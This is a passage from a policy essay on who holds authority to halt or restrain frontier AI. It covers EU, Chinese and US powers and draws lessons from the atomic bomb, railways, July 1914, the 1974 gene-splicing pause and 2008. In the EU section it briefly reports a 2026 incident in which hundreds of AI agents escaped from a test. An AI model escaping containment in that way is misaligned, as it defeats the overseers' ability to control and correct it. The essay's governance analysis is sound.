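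The proposals in Congress have changed accordingly. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. The December bills would all leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft would still override some of those laws.

### Europe's new powers

Of the laws discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act already lets a regulator order a general-purpose AI model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

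The Commission is not yet known to have used its strongest powers, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that even a simple duty can be hard to apply. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* doubts that the break-in qualifies. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and the "property" that an incident must harm seems to mean physical objects. The drafters wrote the definition for AI systems such as medical or industrial software. The Commission has acknowledged in its guidelines that the definition fits frontier models poorly, and it has tried to bring cybersecurity incidents within the rules.

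The best-known loss of control in 2026 might not be a reportable incident under EU rules, and it might also fall outside the American bill it helped to inspire. Legislators tend to define an incident by its victims or by the product that caused it. But it would have been important for a regulator to know that hundreds of agents had escaped from a test, even if they had broken nothing.

Europe's power over training is also limited. The act's main duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it largely exempts research before then. An American developer would lose European customers in a recall, but its researchers in California could keep using the model. To protect its European revenue, a developer might accept demands that it could legally avoid by leaving the market, just as Anthropic accepted reviews by its own government. Europe will have less leverage if companies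 come to value their best models more for doing research than as products to sell.

### China and its developers

Chinese officials can direct companies without publishing a rule. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Earlier that year, American newspapers reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI researchers from visiting the United States. An American president who wants a company to stop buying a product usually has to persuade the company or find a statute that authorizes the order.

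Both instructions served to reduce China's reliance on foreign technology and protect its secrets. They suggest that Beijing could stop a developer quickly, but not that it would do so because a model was dangerous. The 2023 rules exempt internal use, so a decision to halt internal research would probably depend on what senior officials knew and feared.

The US Commerce Department also has some control over Chinese developers, because they want American chips. In November it issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let them rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. But the department's record has damaged confidence in its judgment. According to a New York Times investigation cited by Lau and colleagues, it approved buyers linked to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Nvidia says it has halted shipments of the chip involved.

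After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Neither government can give orders to the other's developers. The channel could still help with the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint lasts only if each side notices quickly when the other speeds up. To detect this, the two governments would have to exchange information about capabilities as well as incidents, and each would first have to get that information from its own companies.

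### Late but working, or gathered in one office

One interpretation is that institutions acted late but are now doing their job. Commerce acted within days of a risky release and withdrew once Anthropic agreed to closer testing. A judge stopped the government from punishing a company that had criticized it. States passed laws despite pressure from the president, and Congress went from vague statements to detailed bills in a few months, with some support in both parties.

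The other interpretation is that authority is becoming concentrated around the president. He signed the accord and the review order, and his task force reports to him and his chief of staff. His Commerce Secretary cut off two models without publishing a reason. After the president intervened, a board took back the chief executive it had let go.

The second interpretation better fits what has happened so far in Washington. The first relies heavily on events that have not happened yet, such as audits that the companies have promised and bills that Trump may veto. The best evidence for it comes from the courts and the states, which have limited the president in particular cases but have not decided whether any model should go ahead.

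The president has less power over AI companies than it seems, however. His administration has influenced who may use a model, which supplier the Pentagon buys from and who runs a chip company. It is not known to have stopped a training run or kept a developer from using a model to build the next one, and the companies themselves decided on the pauses of 2026. Trump has the most effective power to halt a release, but he opposes most measures that could slow the industry, so he is among the least inclined to use that power for caution. A later president could have the same powers and want to slow the industry.

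The bills in Congress would improve on this mainly by making the power lawful and open. A regulator with published standards would have to explain a refusal, and a company could challenge it. But the power would stay with the president, who can dismiss the Commerce Secretary. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could decide which developers may automate their research to keep a rival from getting ahead. Anthropic's draft addresses that danger by requiring a judge's approval, but it sets the standard of proof so high that difficult cases might never reach the judge. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary halt a model immediately for a short period, on evidence well short of proof, and requiring a judge to approve any longer halt.

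## The atomic bomb: who decided, and which institutions held

Since August 1945, American presidents have decided whether anyone may use the country's nuclear bombs. The bills in Congress would create a similar power over AI models. Historians can now read most of the minutes, memos and diaries from the early nuclear years, so they can compare who was supposed to decide with who actually did, which nobody outside the AI companies can do for AI.

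This section covers four decisions: using the bomb on Japan, offering to put atomic energy under international control, building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and settling who could order any later nuclear attack.

### Japan, 1945

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the bomb, kept its scientists out of policy almost from the start. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), President Franklin Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and his science administrator, Vannevar Bush, then told the physicists not even to discuss it. Ord, a philosopher, calls this a large mistake, because the physicists did much of the best thinking about the weapon and the politicians gave the subject so little time.

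Roosevelt died in April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, relied on Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who chaired an advisory group called the Interim Committee. On 31 May the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them. The group discussed this over lunch and rejected it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Members worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a warning would spoil the shock. The committee preferred to strike without warning at a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

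Three objections followed within seven weeks, all of them among the documents in Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*:

- **12 June:** a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. Their report predicted an arms race by the morning after the world learned of the bomb. Four days later, the Interim Committee's own panel of physicists, which included Robert Oppenheimer, recommended early military use.
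- **27 June:** Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, asked for a preliminary warning to Japan. The committee had reaffirmed its plan six days earlier and did not change it.
- **17 July:** Leo Szilard, who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, petitioned Truman with 69 colleagues. They wanted Japan to hear the surrender terms in detail first, and Truman to weigh the arms race that might follow.

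Szilard's petition never reached the president. According to the Nuclear Museum, it went to the physicist Arthur Compton, then to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer, and then to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves held it until August, when one of Stimson's assistants filed it as secret. Ord writes that Secretary of State James Byrnes stopped it. The museum's account is more detailed. Szilard had made similar arguments to Byrnes in person that spring, which may explain the confusion.

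Groves was also looking for ways to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows him writing to Winston Churchill's science adviser for help. Ord adds that Groves later dismissed many of those who signed. Staff objections are of little use if they have to go through the manager they criticize. OpenAI's limits on who may talk to its assessors create a similar problem.

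Hardly anyone used the stronger check of leaving. Many of the physicists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up serious work on one in 1942. Joseph Rotblat was the only person of note to leave before the bomb was finished. He left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans were not close, but agreed to tell his colleagues that his reasons were personal.

An international rule was no more effective. Under the wartime Quebec Agreement, neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against others without the other's consent. In June, the Interim Committee recommended scrapping that clause. Britain consented to the bomb's use in early July, having had no real part in choosing the targets, and gave up its right of consent in 1948.

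### How much Truman knew

Hunt, in *The Atomic Bombs and the End of World War II*, finds very little documentary evidence that Truman ever made an affirmative decision to use the bomb. The historian Robert Norris, whom Burr quotes, thinks Truman merely decided not to override existing plans. The usual account is that Truman weighed the alternatives and ordered the bombing. Stimson supported that account in 1947 while answering critics of the bombing, writing that the final decision was Truman's and that he had been responsible for recommending it to Truman, as Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* reported.

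Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, goes further and argues that Truman misunderstood the plans. Truman's first full briefing, on 25 April, lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page report, and Truman complained that he did not like reading papers. In July, Stimson persuaded him to spare Kyoto, the military's first choice of target. Truman wrote in his journal the next day that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Many historians think he was deceiving himself. Wellerstein thinks he honestly believed Hiroshima was a military installation, when it was a city with a base in it.

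Groves drafted the written order of 25 July for the air force to drop additional bombs as soon as they were ready. Stimson and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, approved it. By some accounts Truman did too, but Wellerstein told Thomas (2026) in *Q&A* that he has seen no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw it. Wellerstein also believes that nobody warned the president about the second bomb, which destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August.

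Wellerstein acknowledges the leaps in his argument, and gaps in the documents limit it. Stimson and Truman were both at Potsdam that July and could have discussed the order without writing anything down. If Wellerstein is right, though, the bombing of Nagasaki fits the bypassed form of breakdown, because Truman had formal authority but did not make the decision, which his subordinates thought he had already made.

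On 10 August, Groves told Marshall in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Historians disagree about how Groves acted. Wellerstein finds that he did everything he could to get the next bomb ready, while the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* says that Groves recommended delaying its shipment.

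Truman had not ruled out another attack. The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British telegram that portrays him weighing a third bomb hours before Japan's surrender reached him. Marshall's note had only ensured that the decision would be Truman's. Presidential control of nuclear weapons thus began with one handwritten sentence, after the air force had already bombed two cities.

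### A safety check that nobody outside could review

The project had earlier faced a question much closer to the ones AI developers face. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to set off a spreading reaction in the air or the oceans, which would have killed everyone. Oppenheimer took the danger seriously and told Compton, who later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk.

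Further calculations soon convinced the team, correctly, that the reaction was impossible. Ord still doubts that they handled the risk well. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the scientists badly wanted the bomb to be possible. He thinks the chance of a major error in the calculation should have been below 1% for such a risk.

His evidence is a later mistake. In 1954, Los Alamos physicists expected the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb to release as much energy as 5 million tons of TNT. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, and the bomb released three times as much energy as they expected. They had spent much longer on that calculation than on Teller's.

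Ord suggests two remedies that would have worked even in wartime. A "red team" could have built the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists could have tackled the problem without seeing the first group's answer. Both remedies would also suit an AI developer that cannot publish its test results. But they would not have settled who was entitled to accept whatever risk remained. A handful of scientists accepted that risk in 1942 on behalf of people who had never heard of the project.

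### International control in 1946

In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea and Roosevelt did not pursue it. Soviet spies were supplying much of the information anyway. Ord's table shows that Moscow had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945.

The first official American plan came from a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public official who had run a large federal power agency. Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. According to *The failed plan to centralize the nukes*, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 concluded that ordinary inspections would not be enough. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. The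 authority would also do its own research, since people who only inspected would not know enough to recognize a new threat.

The plan was clever because it made cheating easy to recognize. Under ordinary inspections, a country could claim that its uranium plant was for electricity. Under the plan, only the Authority could run such plants, so any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

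Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch first toughened it, calling for certain punishment of violators that no great power could veto. On 14 June he told the UN that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all atomic weapons before working out controls, and keeping the veto.

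Much of the quarrel was about whether controls or disarmament should come first. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans, if they disarmed first, would lose their advantage before anyone could check that the Soviets were not building a bomb. In December, the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued without agreement until the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

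Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that fear of an extremely dangerous technology can win broad support for radical plans, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. They think secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful part. Public opinion could favour cooperation, though it was poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Experts mattered most when they understood politics. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the policymaking as closer to "muddling through" than to grand strategy.

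Baruch's changes, which some people blame for the failure, seem unlikely to be the main reason for it. The original plan also left the Americans with their bombs until the controls were working, and Stalin had given his own bomb programme top priority the previous August. A better-worded offer might have put more pressure on him, but one side would still have had to trust the other for a time.

A treaty between the United States and China to slow AI would have the same awkward period if only one side had to open its data centres at first. Simultaneous steps would help, as would ways to check compliance that reveal little else, neither of which existed in 1946.

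### The hydrogen bomb

By 1949 the United States had a regular structure for these decisions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had put nuclear research, materials and weapons under a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. A General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the commission, and the president had the final say.

On 23 September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. Teller, Lawrence and several senators called for an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. The eight members of the advisory committee who met at the end of October all opposed the programme. Six argued that nobody should ever build the weapon. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build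 it, and thought that any test that broke the pledge would probably be detectable.

The commissioners then voted three to two to advise against the programme. Truman turned to a smaller committee: Acheson, now secretary of state, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal, now chairman of the commission. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and said there was no choice. The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb*, a review of Wellerstein's book, attributes the outcome to domestic politics and the fear that the Soviets would build the weapon first.

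This was not a breakdown as defined here, because the president, not his advisers, had the right to decide, and he heard both sides. But the Soviet test changed what counted as a good argument. The advisers had said that the existing American stock of atomic bombs, far larger than the Soviet one, was enough to deter an attack. In the race model, a leader that far ahead can be more cautious. Truman asked only whether the Soviets could catch up.

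American restraint might not have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness, and Soviet scientists had begun their own work before Truman decided. But the Americans would have lost little by waiting, since nobody knew how to build the weapon until 1951. If a pledge had failed, they would have fallen behind by months and learned something about Soviet intentions.

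In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Kenneth Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, signed the letter listing the charges. Any adviser who watched this would have learned to be careful about opposing the next weapon.

### Command after the war

The scientists did successfully lobby against an early bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy, and the 1946 Act put a civilian commission in charge. For several years the commission kept the bombs while the military had the bombers, so neither could start a nuclear attack alone. In 1948 Truman refused a military request to take over the weapons.

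The separation did not last. In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman sent nine bombs to the Pacific under air force control. Eisenhower moved much of the stockpile to the armed forces, and by the end of the 1950s they held most of it. These transfers were legal because the Act allowed the president to order them.

If the president alone could order a nuclear attack, an enemy might prevent any response by killing him. Eisenhower therefore gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president or had cut him off. His government finished their detailed instructions in 1959, and Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement in some form. Officials continued to assure the public that only the president could order an attack, and the main documents did not become public until the 1990s.

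For a long time, nothing physical stopped an officer from using a nuclear weapon without permission. In 1960, visiting members of Congress were alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe guarded by little more than a lone sentry. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, almost 17 years after Marshall's note. Other forces were slow to adopt them, and missile submarines went without such locks throughout the Cold War.

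Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the air force had set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, officers complied with a safeguard but made it useless because they thought it might interfere with their mission.

The most thorough study of what could go wrong is political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which compares two theories. The first holds that organizations can run dangerous systems almost without error if their leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The second holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems where one fault quickly sets off the next, and that extra safeguards can add new ways to fail. Sagan expected the first theory to do better because no accidental war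 had happened, but he found more support for the second in the military's records.

Two of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In Minnesota, a guard shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At a Wisconsin airfield, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone had been running a test tape just as a satellite appeared.

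People caught both mistakes in time, which an optimist can count in the system's favour. But the organizations learned slowly. In 1979 a training tape again put a false attack, this time a massive one, on the screens of the North American air defence command.

### What the nuclear record supports

| Decision | Formal authority | Who decided in effect | Who was heard | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
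| Use on Japan | The president | Groves, Stimson and Marshall, under a plan Truman did not stop | The Interim Committee and its physicists; other scientists mostly on paper | 67 days from the May meeting to Hiroshima |
| International control | The UN, subject to a Soviet veto | Truman and Stalin | Scientists, diplomats and, to some extent, the public | 200 days to a vote, and no agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb | The president | Truman | Scientists, commissioners, the Pentagon and a few members of Congress | 130 days after he announced the Soviet test |
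| Later command | The president | Presidents, and commanders with advance permission | Mainly the armed forces | 17 years before Kennedy ordered locks |

The case that institutions held rests on two facts. Civilian control of the military survived a popular general's defiance in 1951, when Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur in the middle of a war. And no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although several nuclear-armed countries have lost or fought to a stalemate in wars they might have tried to win with one.

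The 81 years without a nuclear war are weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99^81, or about 44%. At 0.1% a year it would be 92%, and at 5% it would be less than 2%. So the record is good evidence against a very high risk, but it hardly helps distinguish a tolerable risk from one that would probably cause a catastrophe within a century or so.

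The institutions also had time to improve. Truman could tighten control after Nagasaki because the United States was the only country with the bomb and was winning the war. Kennedy could add locks because nobody had misused an unlocked weapon. Each fix followed a mistake or an alarming discovery, and the first mistakes, though terrible for the people of two cities, still left people able to fix the institutions. Whether AI institutions can also be fixed after failures depends largely on how bad the first serious failure is.

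### Where the comparison fails

Ord asks readers to treat the bomb as a similar case that can inform their thinking about AI, not as an exact guide. He points out that AI is not a weapon, that the world is not in total war, and that companies may take the place of governments. These differences matter, and there are several more.

The Manhattan Project belonged to the state. At its peak it used about 0.4% of American output, and once Truman told Marshall to hold the third bomb, everyone with a bomb was within the chain of command. A president today would have to control several AI companies that own their models and know more about them than his officials do.

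Atomic bombs also need a scarce material. A uranium bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, and separating out the useful part accounted for some 60% of the project's budget. By the end of the war, Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. By contrast, someone who steals an AI model's weights can copy them any number of times. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but a developer can rent them in another country. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments could keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread.

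A nuclear test is an obvious event that can be detected from a distance. American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test within days, and everyone could agree that something had changed. AI improves a little with each model, and no instrument can detect a training run from the air. If a committee waits to meet until AI has its equivalent of the first atomic test, it may never see a clear signal to do so.

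The public had also seen pictures of what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and the Baruch Plan still failed. In a passage on the plan, BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that later technologies may do no such visible harm before governments try to control them. An AI company also loses money every day it leaves its best model unused, a pressure that governments storing bombs did not face.

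Ord's most direct lesson for AI is that safety research has to go on alongside the rest of the work. Some people would instead build very capable AI first, then use their lead to work out safety just before it becomes dangerous. But Ord estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concedes that Soviet spying may have been unusually good, since it drew on many idealistic communists. The lesson is stronger now than when he wrote it, because developers are only a few weeks apart and so have hardly any lead even without spying.

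AI has a better starting position in one respect, because researchers can publish their fears while the most important decisions are still ahead, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. The atomic scientists could not tell the public what they were building until after Hiroshima. A general blocked Szilard's petition, and the president may have misunderstood the target.

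## Railways, July 1914, gene splicing and the 2008 crash

Frontier AI models, unlike the atomic bomb, belong to private companies, as the railways once did. Other cases resemble AI more closely in speed or in how few people made the decisions. Railway regulators had decades to act, the governments of July 1914 had days, and American officials in 2008 sometimes had a weekend. In 1974 a group of biologists had enough time to halt some of their own gene-splicing experiments.

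### Railways and the wait for a regulator

On the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's opening day in September 1830, one of its engines fatally injured William Huskisson, a member of Parliament. Parliament had more formal control over railways than any legislature now has over AI, because a company normally needed its own act of Parliament to build a line. But it approved most of what investors wanted, passing more than 260 railway acts in 1846 alone, and many of its members owned railway shares or sat on company boards. A government board under Lord Dalhousie had tried to separate the good schemes from the bad, but ministers stopped backing its advice and closed it after about a year.

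Safety rules were also weak. The Board of Trade, a government department, could inspect new lines from 1840 and delay the opening of unsafe ones from 1842. Its inspectors also investigated accidents, but they could only advise companies already running trains. For decades they urged companies to adopt signals that kept trains apart and brakes that worked automatically if a train broke in two. On 12 June 1889, near Armagh in Ireland, part of an excursion train rolled back down a hill into another train, killing about 80 people, many of them children. Within 11 weeks, Parliament made both precautions compulsory for passenger trains.

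American railroads grew from about 30,000 miles in 1860 to more than 160,000 in 1890. The loudest complaints were about prices. A railroad with no competitor in a town could charge farmers more for a short journey than other customers paid for a longer one on the same track, and it might secretly refund part of the charge to a large shipper. Several states capped rates, but in October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could directly regulate traffic between states.

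Congress filled the gap in under four months with the Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce them. But the act did not clearly let the commission set rates, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not. By 1905 the railroads had won 15 of the 16 commission cases that reached the court. Congress did not let the commission set maximum rates until 1906, or suspend a rate increase during an investigation until 1910.

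For 19 years, the country's railroad regulator could not do the main thing people wanted from it. This suited some railroads. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition, because it satisfied the public demand for supervision but supervised almost nothing. The White House accord of 2026 may likewise satisfy demand for oversight without providing much, since it provides for auditors and committees but no penalties.

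By the middle of the twentieth century, economists were accusing the Interstate Commerce Commission of protecting railroads and trucking companies from competition. Congress removed much of the commission's control over rates in 1980 and abolished the agency at the start of 1996.

People who expect institutions to cope with AI can point out that both countries did learn to govern their railways. They could learn slowly because even a terrible accident killed dozens of people, not millions, and a company could not copy its tracks to another country. If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, regulators may have time to make the same mistakes and correct them. In a fast transition, a regulator that waited 19 years for its main power would get it too late.

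### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Governments then had more than three weeks to think. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 and 6 July. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, whose agreement Vienna needed, opposed an attack on Serbia until mid-July.

The pace changed on 23 July, when Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands it had written to be unacceptable.

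- **25 July:** Serbia accepted most of the demands, and Austria-Hungary broke off relations.
- **28 July:** Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read the Serbian reply and thought it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and stop there. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, passed the idea on late and in a weaker form. Austria-Hungary declared war that day.
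- **29 and 30 July:** Tsar Nicholas II ordered the whole Russian army to mobilize, cancelled the order after a telegram from Wilhelm, and gave it again the next afternoon under pressure from his ministers and generals. His chief of staff had promised to smash his own telephone once he had the order, so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again.
- **31 July to 4 August:** Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilizing, then declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium. Britain declared war on Germany.

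Europe's great powers had an informal practice of holding conferences in such crises, and one in London had helped to contain the Balkan wars a year earlier. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed another on 26 July, but Germany refused. Legislatures were little help. Austria's parliament had not met since March, and its government was ruling by emergency decree. The German parliament voted on funding for the war after the war had begun.

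The telegraph let governments demand answers within hours, but clerks still had to encode and decode each message, so leaders often replied to proposals that were already out of date.

Railway timetables added to the pressure. Armies mobilized by calling up reservists and moving them by train on schedules that staff officers had spent years preparing. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so every day of Russian mobilization made the plan less likely to work. The plan also depended on seizing the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days. The generals apparently did not tell Bethmann about that step until 31 July.

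On 1 August, Wilhelm mistakenly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Wilhelm still held up a division at the border of Luxembourg for some hours. When he learned that the British offer was a misunderstanding, he let Moltke go ahead.

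The historian A. J. P. Taylor made this the centre of his argument in *War by Timetable* (1969). He thought the statesmen had meant to bluff and the railway plans trapped them. Fritz Fischer, a German historian, blamed choices made in Berlin. Historians who share his view often cite a meeting of December 1912 at which Moltke told Wilhelm that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. Others doubt that the meeting had much effect. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1991 that leaders knew well that mobilization was likely to lead to war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among several governments.

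Taylor's claim is too strong. Russia could have kept a mobilized army behind its border for weeks, and in 1925 General Hermann von Staab, a German railway specialist, published a detailed case that much of the German army could have turned east. But Wilhelm could not check Moltke's answer that afternoon, and nobody had prepared the alternative he wanted. The timetables made waiting look dangerous and left leaders with very few options, though they probably did not make anyone want a war.

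A chief executive who wants to stop a training run could be in Wilhelm's position if the only people who understand the consequences all say that stopping is impossible. A company could reduce this risk by preparing and rehearsing a plan to stop.

After the war, governments tried to allow more time for settling disputes. Members of the League of Nations, founded in 1920, promised not to go to war over a dispute until three months after arbitrators or the League's council had reported on it. The rule was a sensible response to July 1914, but it failed in the 1930s because no power stopped governments that ignored it. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies, which required much less trust than the League's rule.

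### How biologists paused gene splicing

In 1973 researchers in California showed that they could join DNA from different sources and grow it in bacteria. Some biologists feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up genes from a cancer virus and spread. Paul Berg of Stanford had already put off an experiment of this kind after a colleague objected.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. Some of the signatories were well placed to do this work, so they were giving something up. The pause lasted about seven months without a known violation.

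About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

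Conditions were unusually good for self-restraint. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another and depended on public funders who could stop their grants. The technique also offered little money yet, since Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded in April 1976, after the pause had ended. The letter asked only for a short delay to particular experiments.

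Competition put the NIH's gene-splicing rules under strain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with Harvard to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material. The guidelines did not legally bind companies that took no federal money, though these companies generally said they would comply.

At Asilomar, scientists also set the limits of their own debate. They concentrated on accidents and largely left out weapons and the ethics of altering people. But in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents, most without scientific training, studied the dangers. The panel recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. This is a small counterexample to the idea that ordinary citizens cannot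 decide technical questions in time.

From 1978 the NIH relaxed its rules as experience and new experiments suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. The pause was not necessarily a mistake, since nobody had that evidence in 1974. But the biologists never had to maintain their restraint against a large and growing temptation.

He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, alone broke a later norm against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had prohibited this since 2003, and an international summit had called it irresponsible in 2015. Chinese investigators said that he had forged ethical approval. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none of them stopped him or warned the public.

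A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and from March 2021 Chinese criminal law explicitly covered implanting edited embryos, but both came after the children were born. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one researcher broke a norm that thousands of others followed.

Few laboratories could train a leading AI model, because it takes so much computing power, so in this respect frontier AI is closer to 1974 than to 2018. But a biologist who waited in 1974 lost only some months of work, while Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. A pause on frontier AI would therefore probably need something stronger than peer pressure.

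### Weekends in 2008

Before the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, already had the legal power to lend to almost any person or company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". A clause called Section 13(3) had given it that power in 1932. Officials made the main decisions of 2008 quickly, and timed several of them so they could announce them before markets opened on Monday.

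| Dates in 2008 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 March | Lend money to prevent the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns, which JPMorgan then agreed to buy | Federal Reserve, with the Treasury's support |
| 7 September | Take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Their regulator, James Lockhart, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson |
| 12–15 September | Let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail | Paulson and the Federal Reserve |
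| 16 September | Lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG | Federal Reserve, with the Treasury's support |
| 3 October | Authorize a $700 billion rescue fund | Congress and President George W. Bush |

Even the safeguards had exceptions for emergencies. The Federal Reserve's governors normally needed five votes to authorize emergency lending under Section 13(3). In March 2008 two of the seven seats were empty and one governor was travelling, so the four who were available used a provision that let them act without a fifth vote.

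Lehman's collapse shows how hard it can be to tell who really made a decision. Paulson and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve and is now one of Anthropic's trustees, have said that the law did not allow a rescue because Lehman did not have enough collateral. The economist Laurence Ball argued in a 2018 book that the collateral was adequate and that Paulson, as Treasury Secretary, in effect decided against a rescue, although the law gave that decision to the Federal Reserve.

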